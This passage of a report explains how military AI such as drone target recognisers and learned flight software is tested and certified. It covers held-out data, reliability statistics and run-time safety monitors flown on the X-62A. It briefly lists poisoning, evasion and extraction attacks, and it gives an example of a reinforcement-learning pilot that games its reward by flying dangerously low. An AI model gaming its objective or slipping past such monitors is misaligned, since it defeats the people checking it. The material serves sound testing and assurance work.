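The team cannot schedule rain, however. If none falls during its weeks on the range, it loses three flights and 18 of the 54 pairs, half of which don't involve rain. The team also has to decide how many times to repeat each flight, which is a separate statistical question. However the table is arranged, it will not reveal a weakness to snow or burnt-out trucks unless the team includes them.

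The Department of Defense manual lists combinatorial testing among its methods and defines the aim as testing all possible interactions of the inputs. The version that needs the fewest tests covers only every pair of input values, and it suits a first search for faults better than a final judgement.

### Testing the model alone

Before anyone flies, the team runs the recogniser on stored images with known contents. The team measures precision, the share of vehicles identified as trucks that are trucks, and recall, the share of trucks that the model identifies. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is easier to understand but can be badly misleading when targets are rare. If 20 vehicles in 1,000 are missile launchers, a model that never identifies a launcher is 98% accurate but has a recall of zero.

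Images that the model learned from are useless for testing it, because it may have memorised them. The Department of Defense manual therefore separates the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the training set and use the validation set to adjust settings such as the speed of learning. They share the test set with government testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way. Developers never see the fourth set, the independent test set, which has no items in common with the others and includes conditions absent from the training data.

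The fourth set is necessary because developers can fit a model to a test without training on it. If they try 50 versions and keep the one with the best score on the shared test set, part of that score is luck. The operational testers therefore withhold the independent set, with help from a trusted agent whom the programme appoints to look after the data. A rule against common items still allows near-duplicates, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart count as separate items but are almost the same picture. A careful team keeps whole flights, and preferably whole locations, out of the training data. The testers can check for such overlaps only if the contract gives them access to the training data, and the manual tells programme managers to arrange that access.

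A secret test set also becomes less useful with repeated use. Each time the testers report a score and the developers revise the model in response, the developers gain a little information about the hidden images. The manual calls for expanding the set over time to make it more comprehensive, and adding new images also helps with this problem.

Testers can also fuzz test the model by feeding it random or malformed inputs, or give the same image to several similar models and investigate where they disagree. CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability programme offers software for testing models and making the results reproducible.

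The manual sets no general pass mark. A model fails if it misses the figures in the programme's own requirements, and the developers then retrain it. A model that performs very badly in one important condition should fail even if its average is good. Training twice on the same data can produce different models, so a pass applies only to the version the team tested.

### Putting the model into the system

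A model that recognises trucks well on a large computer may do worse on a drone. Engineers often compress the model to fit a small processor, for instance by storing its numbers less precisely. The camera also shakes, the video link drops frames, and a second program has to track each truck after the model finds it. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to test the model together with these other parts, on the planned hardware or in a realistic substitute. If a system contains several models, testers have to consider each one and their combined result.

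The team now measures delay, behaviour when a part fails, and the consequences of each kind of error. A missed frame is harmless if the tracker fills the gap, but a false detection is much worse if the tracker holds it for a minute and the drone turns to follow it. The system can fail this stage even if the model's precision and recall have not changed.

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems describes several methods for running tests. Testers can fly the software on a cheaper surrogate aircraft before risking the real one. They can have a computer search a simulation for the conditions at which performance begins to break down. They can also record the system's internal perceptions and choices, which the guidebook calls cognitive instrumentation, to determine whether a drone that missed a civilian car avoided it deliberately or failed to detect it.

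The programme manager must obtain the certifications the system needs, so airworthiness and network security officials can stop the system at this stage, whatever the test team thinks of the recogniser.

### When simulation results count

In a simulation, the team can run all 81 combinations, including those too dangerous to stage, thousands of times. Pentagon testers distinguish live tests with real people and equipment, virtual tests in which real people operate simulated equipment, and constructive tests in which a computer simulates both. They often combine the three types, for example by flying one real drone among 20 simulated ones.

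Before such results can support an operational evaluation, the simulation must pass three checks under a companion manual, 5000.102. Verification establishes that the program does what its designers specified. Validation establishes that it matches the real world closely enough for the intended use. Accreditation is the official decision to accept it for that use, so a simulator accredited for training pilots is not automatically accredited for testing target recognition.

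To validate the truck simulation, the team could recreate the nine live flights in it and compare the results flight by flight. Overall averages are not enough, because the recogniser could find 80% of trucks in both the live and simulated flights even if the simulation is too easy in rain and too hard at dusk. The team should also compare the recogniser's outputs, not just the look of the images, because a scene that looks perfect to a person may lack the sensor noise that causes the software to make mistakes. If the developers trained the model in the same simulator, a good score there may show only that it has learned patterns specific to that simulator.

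The Department of Defense manual focuses validation on how faithfully the simulation represents the system and its environment, and requires testers to track changes to the simulation's hardware and software. A simulation that agreed with live flights in March may need another check after an update in June. If the simulation disagrees with the flights, the team can repair it or restrict its use to the conditions in which the two agreed. Even a validated simulation can't replace the operational test, because a computer model alone does not legally count as one.

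The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) listed virtual environments, human-machine integration and the training of test staff among the US Air Force's shortcomings in AI testing.

### Operators who trust too much or too little

An operator can over-rely on the recogniser by accepting a wrong proposal, or under-rely on it by rejecting a right one. To measure both mistakes, testers show operators scenes whose true contents are known and record every decision.

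Suppose an operator sees 200 proposals, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong. The operator accepts 171 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. The over-reliance rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and the under-reliance rate is 9 out of 180, or 5%. The operator has judged 177 proposals correctly, three fewer than if the software had acted alone. Even so, preventing six attacks on the wrong vehicle may well be worth losing nine real targets. But a commander who assumed that human review would catch most errors would be wrong, and a single score for the whole team would not show that the operator missed 14 of the 20.

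It is hard to collect enough cases in which the AI is wrong. If one proposal in ten is wrong, an operator who sees 40 in a session meets only about four errors. Testers can plant more, but operators who keep meeting errors grow suspicious and stop behaving as they would in the field. Time pressure also affects how much operators rely on the AI, so a relaxed test in an office will probably underestimate over-reliance.

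Testers also ask operators how much they trust the system. They want calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. In 2023 the Pentagon and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up a centre to work on this. At the time, there were no established standards for measuring it, according to Carnegie Mellon's *SEI and DoD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. As part of that effort, Short, Cady and colleagues, in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected measures of trust in AI-enabled armaments from more than 80 soldiers, in settings from table-top exercises to mock combat. Such surveys complement the count of decisions but can't replace it, because a soldier who distrusts a system may still accept everything it proposes when there is no time to check.

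The Department of Defense manual calls for measures including workload, response time, how well users can predict the system's actions, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. It also calls for an evaluation of whether there is confidence between user and system. Confidence alone is a poor criterion, because operators who rely too heavily on the system are also confident in it. The more useful test is whether operators recognise that the system has left the conditions it was built for. If they can't, the system has failed this stage, even if they like it. The service's operational test agency makes that judgement using evidence from the operators.

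### Realistic operations against a simulated enemy

In the operational test, an ordinary unit flies the drone while other troops play the enemy, moving the trucks and parking them among civilian vehicles. Testers record whether the unit stopped the column in time, how often the drone broke down, how much maintenance it needed and how well it survived. The recogniser fails this test if the unit would have done as well without it, even if it met every earlier performance figure.

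The Department of Defense manual requires survivability and lethality tests to include four kinds of attack on machine learning. Poisoning corrupts the model's training data. Evasion deceives the trained model, for example with a pattern painted on a truck's roof. In interrogation, the attacker queries the system to obtain information, and in extraction, the attacker retrieves specific information from its data. Testers can stage evasion on a range, but they have to examine poisoning much earlier, while they still have access to the developer's data.

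The test agency holds a readiness review before the operational test, and under the manual, testing continues after the system is fielded. Testers have to support monitoring for drift, a gradual change in the incoming data that can make a model less reliable. They also have to support ways for units to return to an earlier version if the current one goes wrong.

### How test programmes go wrong

Programmes often bring in testers too late. By then, the contract may give the government no right to see the training data, and the designers may have left out a way to record what the software perceived. Adding either later takes time and money, so the programme has a strong reason to go ahead without it. To try to prevent this, the Department of Defense manual has the test organisations advise on the contract. It also requires AI experts on the test team, though the National Academies found that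 the Air Force lacked AI test staff.

Unrealistic targets are a less obvious problem. A range may own only a few suitable trucks, which stand clean and empty in the same field year after year. If the training images came from that field, the recogniser may have partly learned to recognise the field instead of the trucks. The manual suggests judging whether test data are adequate by how much they differ from the training data and how closely they match the place where troops will fight. Both measures are necessary, because a thousand pictures of trucks in Arctic snow would differ greatly from desert training data but would be little help to a unit bound for another desert.

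A programme should write its pass criteria before seeing the results, because a recogniser can be scored in many ways and one score will nearly always look good. If recall is poor, the programme can report accuracy instead, or if the system performs poorly at night, it can redefine the mission as daytime reconnaissance. Narrowing the mission is sometimes the right decision, since a drone that works only by day may still be worth buying. The programme should then record that the system failed its original requirement, put the new limit in the operators' instructions, and test the narrower claim on data that was not used to choose it.

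## How many trials are enough

Nine flights can show a test team where a truck recogniser goes wrong, but the team needs repeated trials to learn how often. The number of trials depends on the failure rate the team wants to rule out and how sure it wants to be.

### Tests without failures

Suppose a system works on a fraction R of the occasions when troops use it. If the trials are independent, the system gets through n of them without a failure with probability Rⁿ. A system that works 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting through ten trials, so ten successes are weak evidence that it is any better than that. To show reliability R with confidence C, the team must run enough trials that a system with reliability R or lower would seldom get through them all:

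Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln R

At 95% confidence, 1 − C is 0.05. Showing 90% reliability therefore takes at least 29 trials, because 0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047.

| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials if none may fail | Trials if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

For high reliabilities, dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same answer, so showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

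The confidence figure describes the test, not the weapon. At 95% confidence, a system at or below the required reliability would pass at most one time in 20. Confidence and reliability are easy to confuse. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a guide for Army statisticians, gives the pair in the table's first row, 29 trials without a failure or 46 with one, but its summary attaches the pair to 95% reliability at 90% confidence, which would take 45 failure-free trials.

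The last column allows for one failure by adding its probability to the formula: Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C. For 99% reliability, the left side is 5.02% at 472 trials and 4.98% at 473. A programme might pay for the extra 174 trials to reduce the chance of rejecting a good system. A system that works 99.9% of the time would fail the 299-trial test 26% of the time, but the 473-trial test only 8% of the time. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the operational test office, calls the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk.

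The team has to choose between the two tests in advance. If it plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 if it sees one failure, a system with exactly 99% reliability has a 7.6% probability of passing, because it gets two attempts.

For equipment that runs continuously, testers count hours. If failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Showing with confidence C that the rate is no higher than λ therefore takes at least −ln(1 − C) ÷ λ failure-free hours, or about 3 ÷ λ at 95% confidence. DOT&E gives the example of a howitzer that must average 62.5 hours between failures, which gives it a 75% chance of completing an 18-hour mission. Showing that average with 95% confidence takes about 187 failure-free hours, a test an army can easily run.

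### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation sets a far harder target for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, demonstrating this would take about three billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that even at the target rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems. They also noted that the official figure excluded software faults, and that military systems often have lower safety requirements because sophisticated technology also protects the crew from the enemy. But demonstrating even a rate of one failure in a million hours would take three million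 hours.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli asked in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* whether a cleverer test could avoid the problem. They considered a requirement of no more than one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Flight-control software handles at least ten inputs a second, so to meet it the software could fail on no more than about three inputs in a million billion. At that rate, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

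One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system handles few inputs. Having separate teams write several versions that vote on each answer would help if the versions failed independently, but experiments had given no good reason to assume they do.

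Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which starts with a stated belief about the failure rate and revises it as results come in. If an observer has no prior knowledge, the probability that a system will survive another s hours after running for t hours without failure is t ÷ (t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is only 50%. For a test of only 1,000 hours to support a median of a million hours before the next failure, the observer must already believe something close to that before testing begins.

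That belief could come from other evidence, such as mathematical proofs or the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence helps, but found that it fell well short of what was needed. For instance, if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance of an eleventh success at only 11 in 12. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they said they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit, since what testers can show depends on the system and on the resources they have. Their argument therefore does not rule out useful testing of military AI. Although testers would struggle to show that a recogniser will almost never cause a catastrophe, they can easily check whether it finds 90% of trucks.

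### How the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that the trials are independent, that test conditions occur as often as they will in use, and that the system stays the same.

Suppose a team collects its 299 successes on 13 flights, with 23 trucks on each. If light and weather largely determine the results, the trucks on one flight tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the team has only 13 independent trials, which show 79% reliability instead of 99%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats the chance that one failure follows another as a second unknown. In a simple model of this kind, if half of all failures are followed directly by another, showing 99% reliability takes 591 trials without a failure.

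The mix of test conditions can change a score even when the software stays the same. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, accuracy is 90.7%. Wiesbrock proposes modelling how often each condition occurs and drawing the test cases from that model.

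Testing on the expected mix of conditions works for pets and, with good records, for weather, but an enemy chooses conditions deliberately. Suppose a recogniser finds 90% of trucks except at night under netting, where it finds none. If 5% of the enemy's trucks move at night under netting, it finds 85.5% overall. If the enemy notices and moves half of them that way, it finds 45%. To make a claim that holds for any mix, the team has to test each combination of conditions separately. With three kinds of light and three of camouflage, showing 99% reliability in all nine combinations takes 2,691 trials, and those trials would not cover any new tactic.

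Software updates violate the third assumption. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested.

### What a monthly update costs

Suppose, for illustration, that a programme has to show 99% reliability, each trial costs $2,000, and the range can run 15 trials a day. The 299 trials needed would take 20 working days and cost about $600,000. If the developer releases a new version every month and each release voids the earlier evidence, the programme would need 3,588 trials a year, costing about $7.2 million.

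Time is a bigger problem than money. A month has about 21 working days, so the team finishes testing each version roughly a day before the next one arrives. If the range can run only ten trials a day, the team never finishes one version before the next arrives. Testing one version to 99.9% reliability would take 200 working days. A monthly cycle is plausible, given the Pentagon's goal of deploying new models within 30 days.

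Frequent retesting also produces more false alarms. If all 12 versions work 99.9% of the time, about three will fail the 299-trial test by chance. And if the programme can run only 100 trials a month, it can never show more than 97% reliability at 95% confidence, even after years without a failure. This is because the count starts again with every release.

Discarding all test results from before an update is usually too strict, since a small update probably leaves most behaviour unchanged. The Department of Defense manual on testing AI requires plans to explain how changes in performance relate to earlier tests and what regression testing follows retraining. It lets testers decide how much the old results should count.

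### Carrying evidence over

DOT&E tells testers who reuse earlier results not to simply add old and new trials together. It recommends Bayesian methods that account for the conditions of each test, and asks programmes to set out the method and its data sources in the test plan. In its example, using prior information shortens a test that allows one failure from 7,780 miles to 2,940, with a 10% consumer's risk in both cases.

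The shorter test depends heavily on the earlier data. The 7,780 miles correspond to a requirement of 2,000 miles between failures. A vehicle that averaged exactly 2,000 would have a 57% chance of passing the 2,940-mile test, so most of the protection against a bad vehicle must come from the earlier data. If those data describe an older version that behaved differently, the buyer has much less protection than the 10% suggests.

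Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to limit this danger. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the lowest confidence in a claim that is consistent with them. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies it to a self-driving car moving from winter to summer in the same city, where the claim is a failure rate of at most one in 1,000. The paper assumes 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and 90% confidence that the car does no worse in summer than in winter.

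After 200 clean summer scenarios, confidence in that claim was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raised it to 89.9%. The winter evidence was worth about 120 summer scenarios. Further winter driving would have added little, because the initial beliefs limited how much winter evidence could raise confidence.

A discount of about eight to one is still useful when the old evidence needs no extra testing. But the car moved to easier conditions, whereas a weapon that goes from a test range to a war usually moves to harder ones. The study also kept the software fixed and left updates to future work. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the mathematics to new versions of a vehicle, but it is hard to justify the belief that the new version is no worse. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent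 way to rule this out was to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure, which is the testing the method was meant to avoid.

Old records may also lack the necessary detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious, if their logs show when software failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. A weapon's log could similarly record a failure without showing whether the weapon overlooked a tank or attacked a bus.

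### Regression tests and replay

A regression test repeats old tests on a new version to find anything that has got worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests covering important cases and past failures, which a computer runs whenever the model or its instructions change. This takes little effort and catches known faults that return, but it can miss new faults that don't show up in the old cases.

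Ordinary software gives some support for that assumption, because engineers can trace which parts of a program depend on the changed code. According to *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026), no such guarantee exists when the change is to a model's learned parameters. Engineers then have to determine by experiment whether a test is safe to skip.

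Small declines are also hard to detect. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, reports a regression only if the drop in the pass rate is statistically significant and large enough to matter. A team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 99% to 98% needs about 1,800 independent runs of each version, by the standard formula for comparing two pass rates. That many runs are feasible with stored images but not with live flights. If a team runs each version only 100 times and finds no significant difference, the failure rate may still have doubled.

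Another option is to give the new model the old model's recorded inputs. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (*Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, 2026) tried this with Claude models that find items on a computer screen by zooming in before they click. The new model reread the views its predecessor had chosen, which took one request per task instead of two to four. This method fell short mainly when none of the old model's close-ups contained the target, which happened in 4% to 18% of tasks. Recorded drone video has the same weakness, because the old software may have chosen where to point the camera.

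Replay did at least as well as the more expensive schemes that added a limited number of fresh runs for each skill. But no skill detectably switched from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, after a model change, so the study could not show whether replay would catch such a reversal, which is the main reason to retest.

### Simulation

Computing power no longer prevents very long tests. A thousand simulators, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, would complete three billion flight hours in 125 days. But Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that easy simulated testing shifts the doubt to whether the test equipment is trustworthy and evaluates the results correctly.

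A team can check a simulator against live flights in rain or at dusk, but not against an event that occurs once in a billion hours, because it has no real examples. If the programmers left out a rare kind of sensor fault, three billion simulated hours will not reveal it. Simulation is much more useful for finding failures, which the team can then try to reproduce on the range, than for proving that none remain.

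### Narrower claims

A programme can also reduce the number of trials by claiming less for the system. If it allows the recogniser to operate only by day, the nine combinations of light and camouflage fall to three, and showing 99% reliability in each takes 897 trials instead of 2,691. This assumes that units will respect the limit under pressure and can tell when they are outside it. Dusk is easy to recognise, but unfamiliar camouflage may not be. Engineers can also reduce what the learned software has to guarantee by adding a simple monitor that overrides it, if the monitor is reliable.

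A claim can also cover a shorter period. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 1,000 hours without failure justify only 50% confidence that the next 1,000 will be failure-free, but 91% for the next 100 and 99% for the next ten. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues that applies this idea to self-driving cars. Operators start with a small deployment and expand it as they accumulate safe experience. An armed force could do the same with a new drone, although each major update or change in enemy tactics would make the drone's record less useful as evidence.

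Staged deployment exposes people to a risk that testing has not ruled out. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a system might enter service under a less strict requirement, at least at first. They argue that this should be a political decision about acceptable risk, and that nobody should stretch the technical evidence to hide that.

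## Certifying learned software for flight

A test team can't begin flight trials until an airworthiness authority agrees that the aircraft is safe enough. Officials therefore have to judge flight software before much flight evidence exists, and no feasible amount of flying could rule out the rarest and most dangerous failures. For decades, aviation authorities have judged software mainly by how carefully engineers wrote and checked it, an approach that suits code written by hand.

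### How aircraft software normally wins approval

The main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. Engineers work out how badly a software failure could affect the aircraft. The severity determines the software's level, from A to E, and the level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
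|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition in every decision, each shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous, with serious injuries or a few deaths | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

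Suppose the landing gear may retract only if the aircraft is airborne, the pilot has selected "up" and no maintenance lock is on. Engineers break this requirement into smaller ones that are precise enough to program from, write the code, and record which requirement each part serves. Reviewers follow these links from requirements to code to check that no function is missing, and from code back to requirements to find code that serves no requirement and so might do something nobody asked for. The developer has to remove or justify such code.

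Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. The three conditions for the landing gear have eight combinations, but Level A requires only four tests. In one, all three conditions hold and the gear retracts. In the other three, only one condition fails, a different one each time, and the gear stays down.

DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to any software level. Regulators assume that the extensive checking it requires leaves few dangerous errors, and the good safety record of airliners gives that assumption some support.

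### Who decides for military aircraft

Civil regulators generally have no authority over military aircraft, which international law treats as state aircraft, so armed forces have their own airworthiness authorities. In the US Air Force, a senior engineering official outside the programme office judges designs against the criteria in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. Britain set up its Military Aviation Authority in 2010, after a review of the crash that killed 14 people on a Nimrod patrol aircraft in Afghanistan. The review found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

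A military authority can approve a few restricted flights without approving full service, for example ten flights below a certain speed over one stretch of desert. It can also accept a higher risk of losing an aircraft that has nobody on board. This flexibility is why learned software has flown fighters while civil regulators are still writing their rules.

The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, ranks software partly by how much control it has. Software that could cause an accident before anyone or anything could intervene needs the most analysis. Software needs less if an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene, so engineers have a strong reason to put one between learned flight software and the control surfaces.

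### Where a neural network breaks the method

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft finds the runway with a camera and a neural network. Engineers can require the network to locate the runway to within five metres from three kilometres away, but they can't break that requirement down into rules about pixels. Training sets the network's millions of weights, and nobody can trace a particular weight to a requirement or tell from the weights whether the network also does something unintended.

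Coverage can still be measured, but the measurements are almost meaningless. The program that runs a network is short, since it mostly multiplies numbers by weights, adds them up and repeats. A few images will exercise every line, even if the weights are random. Classifying the weights as data doesn't solve the problem, because under DO-178C developers should also verify the values in such data files, and a single weight has no correct value to compare it with.

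*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis by the engineering body SAE and EUROCAE, explains why engineers can't reliably use the existing standards for machine learning. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had a similar concern. Its normal process assumes that a designer can readily explain every aspect of the design, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. However, only the learned part poses this difficulty. The operating system, the code that runs the network and everything else on the aircraft can still go through DO-178C.

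### The new rules in late 2026

The replacements are still mostly drafts and plans. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which has gone furthest, sorts AI into three levels by how much it leaves to people: Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 acts under a person's oversight, and Level 3 may operate with little or no human intervention during operation.

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the rules cover Levels 1 and 2, and models that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. Reinforcement learning was to come later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to write the general framework into the regulations for each part of aviation. EASA (2026) listed only the first proposal when it described its recent work to a conference of regulators in September.

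EASA has developed its AI guidance faster than its rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper on AI, which adds coverage of reinforcement learning and Level 3 AI. Consultation on the draft closed on 12 August.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* followed meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023. It separates learned AI, which developers freeze before release, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses. The roadmap is not a regulation, and applicants can't certify anything against it. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report in the US government's transport library, covers three years of work that ended in 2024 and still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

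Both regulators would like an industry standard to refer to, as they do with DO-178C. SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA that month, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. There is no public sign that the standard has been published. EUROCAE also plans a study, due in June 2027, of gaps in the standard's coverage of reinforcement learning.

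That timetable is better for an airline that wants a runway detector than for an air force that wants an artificial fighter pilot. Developers often train such pilots by reinforcement learning, and an uncrewed fighter may have to act without human help. An artificial fighter pilot therefore combines the technique and the level of automation that the rule-writers have left until last. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI has the same gap. The civil documents don't bind air forces, but military authorities already widely use DO-178C and will probably borrow from its successor.

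### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's substitute for tracing code to requirements is learning assurance, a chain of evidence about the data, the training and the finished model. For the runway detector, it would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers define the job and the conditions in which the detector has to do it, such as paved runways, daylight, visibility above five kilometres and a normal angle of approach. They also decide what the aircraft should do outside those conditions.
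2. They turn these conditions into requirements for the data: how many runways, which surfaces and sun angles, and how accurate the labels must be.
3. They collect and label the images, divide them into separate sets for training and testing, and have someone else check for errors and gaps.
4. Before training starts, they write down the type of network, the measure of success and the rule for when to stop, so that other engineers could repeat the process.
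5. They train several candidates and select one.
6. They test the chosen model on images it has never seen. They also check its stability, for instance whether a smear on the lens moves the reported runway by one metre or by fifty.
7. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again.
8. They test the whole landing function against the original requirements and use the results in the aircraft's safety assessment. Once the aircraft is in service, they record which version it carries and watch for declining performance.

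A reviewer can now trace each group of images to a requirement, but still can't do so for any individual weight. The second step is probably the weakest, because the data can only cover conditions that somebody listed. Neither the sixth step nor flight trials can establish a very low error rate.

Reinforcement learning needs a different version of the chain. The software generates its own experience in a simulator, so the developers don't collect a labelled set of images. They have to justify the simulator and the reward, which is the score that the software learns to maximise. A software pilot that earns points for staying behind an opponent and loses none for flying low may learn to fly very low.

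Learning assurance can make a runway detector more trustworthy, but it's hard to see how it could by itself justify giving a network a Level A function. Designers therefore try to arrange the aircraft's systems so that a wrong output from the network can't destroy the aircraft.

### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a simple monitor checks each command from the learned software and overrides it if the aircraft is about to break a safety limit. Engineers can write the monitor by hand, trace its code to requirements and test it to the highest level. American F-16s already carry such a system for human pilots. When it predicts the jet will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

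Suppose a learned pilot is diving at 250 metres a second. The monitor has to know how much height a recovery would use. If the aircraft keeps its speed, the loss is approximately

V·t·sin γ + (V² ÷ g) × ln[(n − cos γ) ÷ (n − 1)]

where V is the speed, γ the angle of the dive, g the acceleration due to gravity, n the load in g that the aircraft pulls, and t the delay before the pull-up takes effect. With a 4 g pull-up and a delay of one second, recovery from a 10-degree dive takes 76 metres. Recovery from a 30-degree dive takes 403 metres.

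Many times a second, the monitor predicts where the latest command would take the aircraft and calculates the pull-up needed to recover from there. If the pull-up would leave enough height, the monitor passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the pull-up and gives control back once the aircraft is safe. A fixed minimum height would work much less well, because a 403-metre limit would interrupt many harmless shallow dives and a 76-metre limit would act too late to stop a steep one.

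A collision monitor applies the same method to the predicted paths of two aircraft, and turns its own aircraft away when the paths come too close. The two monitors can conflict, because pulling up to avoid the ground may put the aircraft in another's path, so the designers need a recovery manoeuvre that stays within all the limits at once.

The guarantee also depends on how accurately the monitor models the aircraft. If the aircraft is heavier than modelled and can pull only 3 g, recovery from the 30-degree dive takes 538 metres of height. A monitor set to start recovery at 403 metres would act 135 metres too low. Engineers add a margin for such errors, but a large margin blocks manoeuvres the learned pilot may need in combat.

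Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a smoother form of run-time assurance on the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force has modified to run experimental flight software. Their system, Guardrails, doesn't switch abruptly from one controller to the other. It continually simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates a safety value h: the smallest margin to any limit that the aircraft would have during that turn. It then mixes the two commands:

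command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β controls how early the system steps in. If β is 1, the backup has 5% of the control when h is 3, 37% when h is 1, and all of it when h reaches zero.

The team flew 14 test points on five flights in September 2024. A human pilot, standing in for an AI, tried to break through an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a geofence around the permitted airspace, sometimes testing several limits at once. Guardrails kept the jet inside the altitude and position limits every time. The load on the aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the team had limited the command and used a simple model of how the aircraft would respond. The jet also bounced gently near the floor while the pilot pushed against it, and the system began to intervene rather far from the limit.

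Fourteen successes in 14 independent trials would show only about 81% reliability at 95% confidence. The result is stronger than that, because the pilot was deliberately trying to cause failures and the proof covers untested cases. But the proof applies to a simplified model of an aircraft, with no wind and with its mass at a single point. The test also did not show how the system interacts with an AI, which may issue stranger commands than a person would. In a simulation of the X-62A, however, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a related monitor behind a neural network and had it steer the jet away from another aircraft.

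Even a perfect run-time monitor can enforce only limits that someone can write down and a sensor can measure, such as a minimum altitude of 18,700 feet. It cannot enforce a rule like "attack only enemy aircraft", so run-time assurance can make learned software safe to fly without ensuring that it fights well or lawfully.

### AI air combat on the X-62A

The X-62A was the first aircraft that AI flew in dogfights against a human pilot. The trials were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, when developers loaded programs that had fought in simulators onto the jet.

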